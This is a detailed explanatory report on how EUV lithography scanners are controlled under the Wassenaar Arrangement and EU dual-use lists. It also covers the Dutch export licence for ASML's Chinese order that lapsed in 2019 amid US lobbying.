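# EUV lithography scanners on the Wassenaar and EU dual-use lists, and the Dutch export licence withheld for China

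## What is an EUV scanner, and why does exporting one need a licence?

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner is a machine that prints chip patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips. ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these scanners commercially. They are on the European Union's list of dual-use items, which covers products, software and technology with both civil and military uses, so ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government to ship one out of the EU. The government granted a licence for a customer in China in 2018 but, under pressure from the United States, let it lapse unused in 2019. No later licence for China is publicly known.

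### Light of 13.5 nm and light of 193 nm

Chipmakers build a chip in dozens of layers. For each patterned layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and the scanner projects a shrunken image of a master pattern, the mask, onto that film. The machine is called a scanner because the mask and wafer move in step past a narrow slit of light. When the light has covered one field of the wafer, the scanner moves on to the next. Chipmakers then use chemical developing, etching and deposition of new material to turn the image into transistors and wires.

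How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends mainly on the wavelength of the light, λ, and on the numerical aperture, NA, a number for how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror system collects. Engineers write the relation as

smallest half-pitch ≈ k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k₁ is a factor that covers everything else in the process. For a single exposure, k₁ physically cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV scanner, the older type, uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Water between the lens and the wafer raises its numerical aperture to 1.35, so with k₁ at 0.3 it prints a half-pitch of about 43 nm. The first commercial EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but they reach about 12 nm at the same k₁ because their wavelength is fourteen times shorter. ASML's newer EUV model, with a numerical aperture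 of 0.55, reaches about 7 nm.

Chipmakers can use immersion DUV scanners to print patterns too dense for a single exposure by splitting one layer's pattern over two, three or four exposures and interleaving the results. Each extra exposure adds process steps, factory time and chances of misalignment, so at high densities a single EUV exposure tends to cost less and yield more working chips. These advantages don't establish how far a determined chipmaker can get without EUV.

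Air and glass absorb 13.5 nm light, so an EUV scanner keeps the light in a vacuum and directs it with curved mirrors instead of the lenses used in an immersion scanner. To make the light, a powerful infrared laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that emits light at that wavelength. ASML needed about two decades to make the technology reliable enough for mass production. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon sell DUV scanners but never brought an EUV scanner to market.

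The Dutch decision carries unusual weight because no competitor abroad sells EUV scanners. A government that restricts an export normally has to worry that a foreign supplier will fill the order, but a customer the Dutch government turns down has nowhere else to buy.

### From the Wassenaar list to EU law

The listing comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states that limited exports to the Soviet bloc. Its plenary normally meets each December and takes all decisions by consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. The Netherlands, the United States and Russia are members, but China is not.

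Wassenaar members decide by consensus what goes on the list, but each decides for itself whether to license an export, whereas under COCOM one member could block another's sale. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and its secretariat calls its decisions "politically binding" in a chapter on the Arrangement for a World Trade Organization guide. The founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), makes allowing or denying a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members report certain refusals to one another, but one state's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. For goods on two shorter lists of especially sensitive items, a government that approves essentially the same deal another member refused in the past three years must notify the other members within 60 days, but it does not need their consent.

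Both sides of a dispute over China could also cite the Arrangement's founding text. It says the Arrangement targets no particular country or bloc and leaves genuine civil trade alone, which would help a Chinese maker of phone processors. A government worried about China's armed forces could cite the aim, on the same page, of keeping sensitive dual-use items from military end-uses where a state's behaviour is a cause for "serious concern". The Arrangement has no court to settle which reading prevails, so each member government applies its own.

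The controls get their legal force from the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, whose Annex I is a common list of controlled items. Under Article 17, the European Commission amends that list in line with what member states have accepted in Wassenaar and similar forums. The Council and the European Parliament have two months to scrutinise each update. Once in force, the text is "directly applicable in all Member States", according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025). A control agreed in Wassenaar as a political commitment therefore becomes legally binding on companies in the Netherlands without a vote in the Dutch parliament.

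Copying the Wassenaar list into the EU list takes time. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the 2025 update drew on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, and the Official Journal published it eleven months later, on 14 November 2025.

Annex I is also no longer just a copy of the Wassenaar list. Changes to that list require consensus, so a single member can hold them up, and the European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of agreed changes to Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine. In May 2025 the EU's member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments of their own, and the Commission added the extra items to Annex I that November. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), from the trade-software company AEB, lists equipment for EUV lithography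 among its additions, under the newer entry 3B501. The older entry 3B001.f, which covered EUV scanners when the Dutch government dealt with the Chinese order, came from the Wassenaar list.

Under Article 3, anyone who exports an item listed in Annex I needs an authorisation, the EU's word for a licence. The article does not prohibit the export, and neither it nor 3B001.f names a country. "Export" means sending an item out of the EU's customs territory, and it includes sending controlled software or technology out electronically. Delivering an ASML scanner to a factory in Ireland is therefore not an export, but delivering it to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or China is, and the licence requirement is the same for all four.

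The destination starts to matter only at the next stage, when a government decides how to license the export. For some goods and destinations, the EU or a member state has issued a general authorisation, which any exporter may use if it meets the conditions. None of these lets ASML sell a new EUV scanner to a Chinese chip factory. The only Dutch national general authorisation in force covers information-security items and excludes China. ASML would need either an individual licence, which covers one customer, or a global licence, which can cover several customers or countries.

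### Who decides, and on what grounds

The authority of the country where an exporter is established grants its individual and global licences, so ASML applies in the Netherlands wherever its customer is. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) on national measures lists two Dutch licensing bodies, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in The Hague and the Central Office for Import and Export, a branch of Dutch customs in Groningen. In practice the exporter applies to the customs office, which processes the application and issues the licence, while the ministry sets policy and decides sensitive cases, such as an EUV scanner for China.

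The exporter must give full information on the end-user, the country of destination and the end-use, and normally also has to provide an end-use statement for an individual licence. Under the 2021 regulation, an individual licence is valid for up to two years unless the authority decides otherwise. The authority may suspend, change or revoke a licence it has granted.

When the Dutch government handled ASML's Chinese order in 2018 and 2019, an earlier law applied, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). Its Article 12 told member states to take into account "all relevant considerations", and listed four kinds:

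- the commitments they had accepted in the export control regimes, Wassenaar among them, and under treaties
- their obligations under sanctions of the EU, the United Nations Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe
- national foreign and security policy, including the considerations in the EU's common position on arms exports
- the intended end-use and the risk of diversion, which means the goods ending up with someone else or in another use

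Article 15 of the 2021 regulation, which replaced the older law in September of that year, has nearly the same list. The main changes are that the EU's own international obligations now count alongside those of its member states, and that an applicant for a global licence should have an internal compliance programme. Dutch officials deciding whether to license a scanner for China in 2026 therefore consider practically the same grounds as in 2018.

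These grounds give the government wide discretion. The word "including" means the list is not exhaustive, and no ground on it has a fixed weight. Sanctions come closest to a hard rule, since a government bound by an embargo has to apply it. Assessing end-use and diversion requires evidence about the particular buyer, such as what the factory makes, who owns it, and whether the machine could serve a military programme. National foreign and security policy is a much broader ground. Here the regulation brings in the common position on arms exports, whose criteria include the security of friendly and allied countries. On the same file, a Dutch minister could therefore lawfully give weight to American fears about Chinese chips and refuse the licence, or find the buyer civilian and the risk acceptable and grant it.

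The authority has to consider the listed grounds, and an exporter can challenge a refusal in the Dutch courts. But the regulation gives the exporter no right to a licence once the end-use looks civil, because under Article 16 the authority "may refuse" one.

EU law also sets no deadline for handling an application, which both regulations leave to "national law or practice". If a government formally refuses a licence, it must notify the Commission and the other member states and review the refusal within three years. Any member state that later receives an application for essentially the same deal must consult the government that refused. Read literally, the text attaches none of these duties to an application that is left undecided. On that reading, EU rules allow a government to keep a machine in the country without announcing a refusal.

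Another EU member state can veto a Dutch export licence only if the goods are on its territory when the exporter applies. That state has 10 working days to object, and its objection binds the authority handling the application. This does not apply to a scanner in Veldhoven. Any other member state that sees a risk to its essential security interests can ask the Dutch to withhold the licence, and the two then consult for up to 10 working days, but the outcome is not binding.

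The United States has neither of these rights, since it is not an EU member, and its membership of Wassenaar gives it no vote on Dutch licences. It can argue, offer intelligence and apply pressure. It can also use its own export law, which under the de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods whose US-made content exceeds a set share of their value. If a scanner exceeded that share, ASML could need an American licence as well as the Dutch one, which would remain valid.

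### Three ways of writing the entry's number

The entry for lithography equipment is numbered slightly differently on different control lists. On the Wassenaar list it is 3.B.1.f, where 3 is the category Electronics, B is test, inspection and production equipment, 1 is the first entry in that group, and f is the paragraph on lithography.

The EU writes the entry as 3B001.f or 3B001f. It pads the entry number to three digits so that the first digit can show where the control comes from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the Missile Technology Control Regime and 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The 5 in 3B501 marks items that EU states agreed to control without waiting for a Wassenaar consensus.

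The number 3B001.f also appears in American documents, where it is called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The shared number makes it easy to move between the lists, but the wording may differ because the United States can amend its own list alone.

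## Which scanners does entry 3B001.f catch, and which does it miss?

Entry 3B001.f covers every EUV scanner and no immersion DUV scanner now on sale. Its paragraph on scanners describes machines by their light and optics, without mentioning ASML or EUV, so anyone with a scanner's data sheet can work out whether it needs a licence. When the European Commission replaced the whole of Annex I in November 2025, the only change it made to this paragraph was to add a cross-reference, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*.

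### Two tests and one formula

The wording appears in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). Paragraph 3B001.f.1 applies to machines that expose a wafer one field at a time, with light or X-rays. That includes scanners and also steppers, an older design that exposes each field in a single flash. Such a machine needs a licence if it meets either of two tests:

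- Its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm.
- It can print a pattern with a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) of 45 nm or less.

A technical note defines the MRF:

MRF = wavelength × K / numerical aperture, with K = 0.35

This is the half-pitch relation with K in place of k₁. The list fixes K, but k₁ varies with the process, so the MRF is a legal measure that can differ from the smallest feature a machine prints.

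For an EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the minimum resolvable feature size is 13.5 × 0.35 / 0.33, or 14.3 nm. For ASML's newer model, with an aperture of 0.55, it is 8.6 nm. Both sizes are far below 45 nm, and both scanners use light with a wavelength far shorter than 193 nm, so they meet both tests.

An immersion DUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 has an MRF of 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50.0 nm, which is 5 nm too coarse for the resolution test. It also fails the wavelength test, because 193 nm is not shorter than 193 nm. (The argon fluoride laser in these machines actually emits at about 193.4 nm.)

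A better lens would not change that result. To reach an MRF of 45 nm with 193 nm light, a scanner would need a numerical aperture of about 1.50. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer, which is about 1.44 for water at this wavelength. Even a perfect lens would therefore reach only 46.9 nm. Researchers tried fluids with a higher index in the 2000s, but no manufacturer sold a scanner that used them.

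Either test alone would cover today's EUV scanners. Only the wavelength test covers machines with short-wavelength light and modest resolution. In the early 2000s, toolmakers worked on scanners with 157 nm light before abandoning them. With a numerical aperture of 0.85, such a machine would have an MRF of about 65 nm, too coarse to meet the resolution test, but would still need a licence because of its light source.

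Neither test accounts for multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker splits one layer over several exposures. The formula describes a single exposure, so an immersion scanner's MRF stays at 50.0 nm even if its owner uses it to make much denser patterns. Later controls on immersion scanners addressed this gap.

### When immersion scanners needed a licence

The thresholds used to be stricter. In the list attached to the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, the wavelength test covered light sources shorter than 245 nm, and the resolution test covered scanners that could print features of 180 nm or finer. A scanner with a 193 nm source therefore needed a licence whatever its resolution.

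By 2019 the EU list had the present figures of 193 nm and 45 nm, so the Wassenaar members had released immersion scanners from the common list during the 2010s and the EU had followed. Members regularly relax thresholds as a technology spreads, and by then both ASML and Nikon were selling immersion scanners to chipmakers in several countries. The old wavelength figure still appears in 3B001.h, which covers certain masks for use with light shorter than 245 nm.

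The change made no difference to EUV scanners, which meet both the old and the new thresholds. When the Dutch government dealt with ASML's Chinese order in 2018 and 2019, ASML needed a licence to send China an EUV scanner but, because of the change, did not need one under 3B001.f to send its best immersion scanner.

### Components, software and know-how

The heading of 3B001 covers "specially designed components and accessories" for the equipment it lists, as well as complete scanners. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV scanners. It can send them to Veldhoven without an export licence because they stay inside the EU, but it would need one to send them to China. A standard pump or cable is not controlled just because ASML builds it into a scanner.

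Annex I applies equally to new and used goods. Intel would need a licence from the Irish authorities to sell a used EUV scanner from its Irish factory to a buyer outside the EU.

Software and technical knowledge have their own entries:

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software specially designed for developing or producing the equipment |
| 3D002 | Software specially designed for using it |
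| 3D003 | Software that models the printing process in order to design patterns for EUV masks |
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing the equipment |

In these lists, "technology" means specific technical information, such as drawings, models and instructions. An engineer in Veldhoven who emailed the design of an EUV light source to a colleague in Shanghai would be exporting technology. The control exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

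The controls on know-how for running a scanner are looser. Entry 3E001 covers technology for development and production, but not use. A general note also exempts the minimum technology a customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine whose export a government has authorised. The note does not exempt spare parts, so a specially designed replacement part still needs its own licence or must fall under an existing one.

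Annex I also covers some of the supplies an EUV scanner needs. Entry 3B001.j covers mask blanks, which are unpatterned plates with a reflective coating of molybdenum and silicon, used to make EUV masks. Entry 3C002 covers light-sensitive films optimised for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm. A country that built its own EUV scanner would still depend on export licences to buy these supplies from the EU.

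The rest of 3B001.f covers imprint machines, which press a pattern into a film like a stamp, if they can produce features of 45 nm or less. It also covers certain machines that use a focused beam to write patterns onto masks or directly onto wafers.

### The Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024

Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state require licences for items not listed in Annex I, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power for a regulation on advanced chipmaking equipment that took effect on 1 September 2023.

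The regulation required an export licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Overlay measures how accurately the machine places one layer on top of another. In practice, the requirement covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models.

Multiple patterning depends on overlay because the lines of one exposure have to fit between those of another, and a small shift can ruin the circuit. Two scanners with the same light and lens can therefore have the same MRF but differ in how useful they are for advanced chips.

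On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i models, affecting a small number of customers in China.

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The United States already required its own licence to ship them to certain Chinese factories. After the change, ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences to export these machines. There is still disagreement over whether the United States should push for tighter limits. *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (The Star, 2026) reports that EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has raised concerns about one American bill, the Match Act.

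A national list has a narrower legal reach than Annex I because it binds only exporters in the country that adopted it. Unless an entry provides otherwise, the list applies to exports to every destination outside the EU. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states can impose their own licence requirements on the same items under Article 10. The narrower reach hardly mattered for new ASML scanners, which leave from the Netherlands, but it mattered more for used machines and components elsewhere in the EU, where the outcome could depend on which government handled the export.

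### How 3B501.f brought immersion scanners into Annex I

In November 2025 the Commission added a second lithography entry, 3B501.f, to Annex I. It repeats the wavelength test of 3B001.f, so EUV scanners now fall under both entries. For machines with light of 193 nm or longer, it sets two conditions, and a scanner has to meet both:

- an MRF of 45 nm or less, this time with K = 0.25
- a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nm or less

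The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. Dedicated chuck overlay is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern to one that the same machine printed earlier.

The MRF threshold is still 45 nm, but the lower K changes the result. An immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 now has an MRF of 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm, compared with 50.0 nm under 3B001.f. A K of 0.25 is the physical limit for a single exposure, so 3B501.f rates a scanner by its best theoretical resolution. The newer formula also specifies the "maximum" numerical aperture, so the setting at which a customer plans to run the machine doesn't affect the result.

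The table applies both formulas to typical scanners. "Dry" means that there is air between the lens and the wafer.

| Scanner | Numerical aperture | MRF under 3B001.f | Covered by 3B001.f? | MRF with K = 0.25 | Covered by 3B501.f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14.3 nm | Yes | 10.2 nm | Yes, by wavelength |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8.6 nm | Yes | 6.1 nm | Yes, by wavelength |
| Immersion DUV, 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | No | 35.7 nm | Yes, if overlay is 1.50 nm or less |
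| Dry DUV, 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | No | 51.9 nm | No |
| Dry DUV, 248 nm | 0.93 | 93.3 nm | No | 66.7 nm | No |

With K at 0.25, a 193 nm scanner needs a numerical aperture of about 1.07 to reach an MRF of 45 nm. A dry scanner cannot reach that aperture, because the refractive index of air limits it to about 1. The resolution condition therefore excludes dry 193 nm scanners from the entry, and the overlay condition excludes older immersion scanners.

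The 1.5 nm overlay limit in 3B501.f leaves out some capable machines. ASML gives its NXT:1980Di an overlay of 1.6 nm, just above the limit. A chipmaker would hardly notice that difference in what the machine can do, but a legal threshold has to fall somewhere. Under the Commission's 2025 wording of the entry, any licence requirement for the NXT:1980Di has to come from the Dutch national rules of 2024.

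The update also added entry 3B501.l, which covers EUV masks for circuits outside the older mask control, and 3B501.m, which covers EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask. The software entry 3D002 now extends to the scanners in 3B501.f.

### Why the EU stopped waiting for consensus

The "500 series", which includes entry 3B501, was the first part of the EU list to go beyond what the international regimes had agreed. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* called this a "shift in export control policy".

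The Commission had set out its aims in a January 2024 white paper. It wanted a way to add items to the EU list that most regime members supported but some had blocked, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. It also wanted the same public controls to start at the same time in all 27 member states, which separate national lists could not guarantee.

The European Commission blames the deadlock mainly on Russia in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025). Russia has a clear motive to obstruct, since many Wassenaar members have imposed sanctions on it, and the consensus rule lets it block decisions.

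But the memorandum describes the regimes in general and does not show that Russia vetoed a proposal on immersion scanners. Wassenaar members keep their negotiations confidential, and other members might also have had doubts about a control that mainly affects sales to China. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Russia generally made agreement harder and the EU decided to act without it.

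The legal basis depends on how one reads Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which refers to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the international regimes. On a strict reading, this would cover only what a regime as a whole has adopted. The Commission reads it more broadly in its memorandum, including commitments that EU states have made as Wassenaar members on items that Wassenaar has not yet added to its list.

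The advantage of the broader reading is that one opponent can no longer freeze the EU list. However, it fits the wording somewhat awkwardly, because a promise among EU governments is not obviously a commitment within Wassenaar, and one EU member, Cyprus, does not belong to the Arrangement. The Council and the European Parliament could have objected to the update during their two-month review, but they did not.

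The update entered into force on 15 November 2025, less than six months after the member states' notification on 23 May, which is quick for export control. The Commission's power to make such updates initially ran for five years from 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for extending that power by another five years.

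### The update of November 2026

The EU expanded the 500 series again with Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, published in the Official Journal on 19 November 2026. AEB's list of additions to 3B501 includes equipment for EUV lithography, for EUV masks, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the EUV additions more narrowly, as equipment for developing and inspecting masks.

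Neither account mentions a change to 3B001.f or to the overlay limit in 3B501.f. But both cover only some of the changes, and the Commission said it was also modifying some existing control parameters, so either entry may have changed.

Both lithography entries already covered any scanner that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, including EUV scanners. The new item for "EUV lithography" therefore more likely concerns equipment used alongside the scanner.

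## Why was ASML's licence for China not renewed in 2019, and what did the United States do?

The licence expired on 30 June 2019 before ASML had shipped a scanner under it, and the Dutch government left ASML's application for a new one undecided. American officials had been urging the Dutch to stop the sale since 2018, because US law gave them no way to block it themselves. There is good evidence for this pressure, but it is harder to tell how much it influenced the Dutch government, which has never published its reasons.

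### The order and the licence of 2018

ASML received its first Chinese order for an EUV scanner in April 2018. ASML does not name its customers, but Nikkei Asian Review soon identified the buyer as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) put the price at $120 million, and later reports gave figures as high as $150 million. By comparison, TSMC of Taiwan had ordered eight EUV scanners, Samsung six and Intel three.

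SMIC came close to confirming the order in November 2019, when it told a Shanghai newspaper that the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports*.

The Dutch government granted the export licence in 2018, as two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters (*Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, January 2020). ASML also said in 2018 that the Dutch and European authorities allowed it to sell the machine to Chinese customers (Nikkei Asian Review, 2019).

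The delivery date then slipped. In May 2018 Nikkei expected SMIC to have its scanner by early 2019, according to CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018). By November 2019 one of Nikkei's sources was describing a plan to deliver it at the end of that year and finish installation by mid-2020. ASML would have shipped under its existing licence on the first schedule, but needed a new one for the second. None of these reports explains the change.

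### Why Washington had to persuade

After the Dutch granted the licence, American officials spent months looking for a legal way to block the sale. Their best candidate was the de minimis rule, under which most high-tech goods made abroad needed an American licence to go to China if US-made components accounted for more than 25% of their value. The calculation counts only components that would themselves need an American licence to go to China.

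Two sources told Reuters that the US Department of Commerce had audited ASML's EUV scanner, and one of them said its American content fell below the threshold, which would be $37.5 million for a $150 million machine. The department has not published the audit, so the exact share is unknown. One of Nikkei's sources said ASML's plant in Connecticut made about a fifth of the components for its machines. Those components may not make up a fifth of the value, but the figure suggests that a lower threshold might have covered the scanner.

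In late 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. It drafted a cut to 10% for sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, but in January 2020 the Defence Department objected that American suppliers would lose revenue. The Commerce Department never brought the cut into force, and in May 2020 it instead widened a different rule, on foreign goods made with American technology, to target Huawei's chip supply.

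In October 2023, the US government made a cut that did affect ASML, lowering the threshold to zero for certain older immersion scanners (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*). ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirms that that month's US rules restricted some of its immersion models.

ASML could not ship EUV scanners to China because it had no valid Dutch licence. Fortune (2024) is therefore wrong to say that American rules imposed in 2019 stopped the sales. *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* (van Gerven, January 2020) noted that the US government formally had no means of forcing ASML to stop.

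The 25% threshold is not part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although accounts of the case often mention the two together. The Wassenaar list applies regardless of where a scanner's parts come from, so an EUV scanner with no American components would still be on it.

The Dutch government used its discretion to treat China differently from Taiwan, although neither is a Wassenaar member. Taiwan was one of the main destinations for ASML's EUV scanners, so China's non-membership does not by itself explain why its licence was withheld. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had told reporters in January 2020 that the company could sell to any of the 42 member countries but needed a licence for China because it was not one of them, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), an article on the news site Optics.org.

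### From the Dutch embassy to the White House

American officials had no legal route to block the sale, so they turned to Dutch officials. Three sources told Reuters that the two sides held at least four rounds of talks. US defence officials attended several meetings to discuss the security risks of the sale. Two other sources said meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and in January 2019.

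During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale, according to three sources. Speaking publicly in The Hague on 3 June, Pompeo asked allies not to do anything that would "endanger our shared security interest", but did not mention chip equipment.

The licence expired on 30 June. Reuters took that date from the Dutch foreign ministry's public database of licences, so it is better supported than most of the story. ASML applied for a new licence the same month, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020).

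Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. A former US government official said that Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials there, and that Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired ASML's technology. Reuters could not establish whether President Trump discussed the sale with Rutte.

Reuters reported that shortly after the visit, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence. The ministry's database listed no new licence in the eight weeks after the old one expired, which is how long officials would normally take to handle a renewal.

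The contents of the intelligence report are still secret, and American motives were probably mixed. According to the Optics.org article, it was unclear whether Washington feared military use of the scanner or wanted to slow China's development of technologies such as 5G. Van der Lugt traces the campaign to late 2017, when the National Security Council warned Trump that China would gain an economic, political and military lead if it built a national 5G network first.

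Van der Lugt also points out that American companies could still sell China their most advanced etching machines in 2019. Chipmakers need etching as much as lithography, so this counts against a purely military explanation, but it does not refute one. A government that wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking would achieve more by blocking EUV scanners, which only ASML sells, than etching machines, which several companies sell.

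### The dispute becomes public

Nikkei made the delay public on 6 November 2019, reporting that the shipment to SMIC was "pending later notice" and citing three people close to the situation. One of them said that ASML was holding the scanner back to avoid upsetting the US government, while also trying not to offend its Chinese customers. American companies accounted for about 16% of ASML's system sales and China for 19%. Nikkei did not say whether the cause was American pressure or the missing permit.

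ASML rejected the first explanation two days later. A spokeswoman told the South China Morning Post that the company "just follows the law" and could not ship while the Dutch government was processing its request. She was right about the law, since ASML needed a licence whatever it thought of American wishes, but her statement did not explain why the government was taking so long.

Reuters offered an explanation in early January 2020, when it reported on the US lobbying. The same day, ASML told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that it was waiting for a new licence because the old one had expired, according to NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020).

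In mid-January, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Xu Hong, told Het Financieele Dagblad that trade relations would suffer if the Dutch kept blocking the export for political reasons. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, replied in the same newspaper, confirming on the record what anonymous sources had told Reuters. DutchNews' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quotes him as saying that the United States had made its view "very clear to the Dutch" and that the technology "does not belong in certain places".

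Dutch politicians disliked being lobbied from both sides. Knoop reported in Het Financieele Dagblad on 16 January that almost every party in parliament agreed the Netherlands decides for itself who gets an export licence. Arne Weverling, an MP for Rutte's own party, said the minister needed no ambassadors to make that decision. Kees Verhoeven, from another governing party, compared the country to a ping-pong ball. Knoop added that the United States could harm ASML economically if the government granted the licence, and that Dutch politicians had trouble acting on their firm words.

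### Did American pressure decide the matter?

Reuters places the decision not to renew after 18 July, when the licence had already been expired for more than two weeks. Van der Lugt writes instead that the Americans convinced Rutte before the expiry date.

The dates in the Reuters account are consistent. The old licence expired automatically on 30 June, so the government only had to decide on the new application, which ASML filed in June. The normal eight-week handling period would have ended between 27 July and 25 August, depending on the filing date, so the White House visit fell within it. Van der Lugt's version is also possible, since Pompeo had spoken to Rutte in early June. In either case, American officials made their request at the highest level before the normal handling period ended.

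The best argument that US pressure worked is that the same cabinet, with the same trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, had approved the export in 2018. The legal criteria and the type of machine had not changed since then. The most visible change was that the US government had spent about a year objecting.

The Dutch government never accepted this account. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Irene Gerritsen, told Reuters that the government had "sovereign discretion" over dual-use licences, and told WorldECR that it weighed economic and security interests. According to a news report in the CIMPLE archive, Kaag said in January 2020 that ministers were still examining the security risks and the country's interests, and would decide in due course. CDRinfo reported that month that the Netherlands had also said it would decide independently of foreign influence.

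There are reasons to take the Dutch position seriously. Much of the Reuters account rests on anonymous sources, and the only source on the White House meeting whose background it gives had worked for the US government. Such people know what the US government asked for, but they are less likely to know how Dutch ministers reached their decision, and they may be inclined to credit their own side. Reuters wrote only that the pressure "appears to have worked", and Hoekstra confirmed that there was pressure but not that it affected the decision.

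The government may also have changed its mind on the merits. If the intelligence report contained real evidence about how China might use the chips, Dutch officials had to consider it. Dutch opinion was also shifting. Knoop describes how ministries, security services and employers worked on a national China strategy in spring 2019 and produced a watered-down compromise between security and economic interests. That suggests the government was divided over China and an ally could sway it, more than that it was already set on refusing the scanner.

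The Dutch government could lawfully count an ally's fears among its own reasons, so the decision could be both sovereign and influenced by the United States. On the available evidence, American pressure was probably the main reason the government did not renew in 2019 the licence it had approved in 2018, but it remains unproven that ministers would have renewed it without that pressure.

The claim has since become widely accepted in Dutch politics. In written questions that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published with the government's answers in October 2024, an MP took it as settled that American pressure had stopped the renewal, though this assumption is not itself evidence that it did.

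### An application left open

The official record suggests that the licence application stayed open, although Reuters wrote that the Dutch government "decided not to renew" the licence, which sounds like a formal refusal.

In September 2020 a parliamentary committee asked Kaag about the status of ASML's licence. Kaag (2020) replied on 27 October in *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking (XVII)*, a letter filed with the trade ministry's budget papers. Kaag wrote that the cabinet never gives information about pending applications, but made a single exception because this one was so important, and attached a confidential annex for MPs only. The letter makes sense only if the application was still pending, sixteen months after the old licence had expired.

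The yearly export control figures in the Dutch government's *Het Nederlandse wapenexportbeleid in 2019* and its successor, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2020*, support this.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use applications refused | 21 | 21 |
| Total value of the refused applications | €5.7 million | €6.5 million, plus one application of unknown value |
| Dual-use exports to China | €70.6 million | €63.2 million |

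One EUV scanner cost about €120 million, and the applications refused in 2019 were worth only €5.7 million in total, so the government almost certainly did not refuse ASML's application that year. The 2020 figures leave a small possibility of a refusal, because the government did not know the value of one refused application for a global licence. But Kaag was still treating ASML's application as pending in late October, so any refusal in 2020 could only have come in the last two months of the year.

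The last row of the table is a check on whether a scanner went to China. Dutch dual-use exports to the country were worth less than one machine in each year. In June 2026 ASML said it had never shipped an EUV scanner to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

Outsiders cannot directly check whether the licence was later refused. The Dutch government publishes a monthly overview of every dual-use licence it grants, with its value, destination and product type. It gives no details of refusals, because these would reveal what it knows about foreign attempts to acquire technology. Neither a refusal nor a withdrawal by ASML has come to light.

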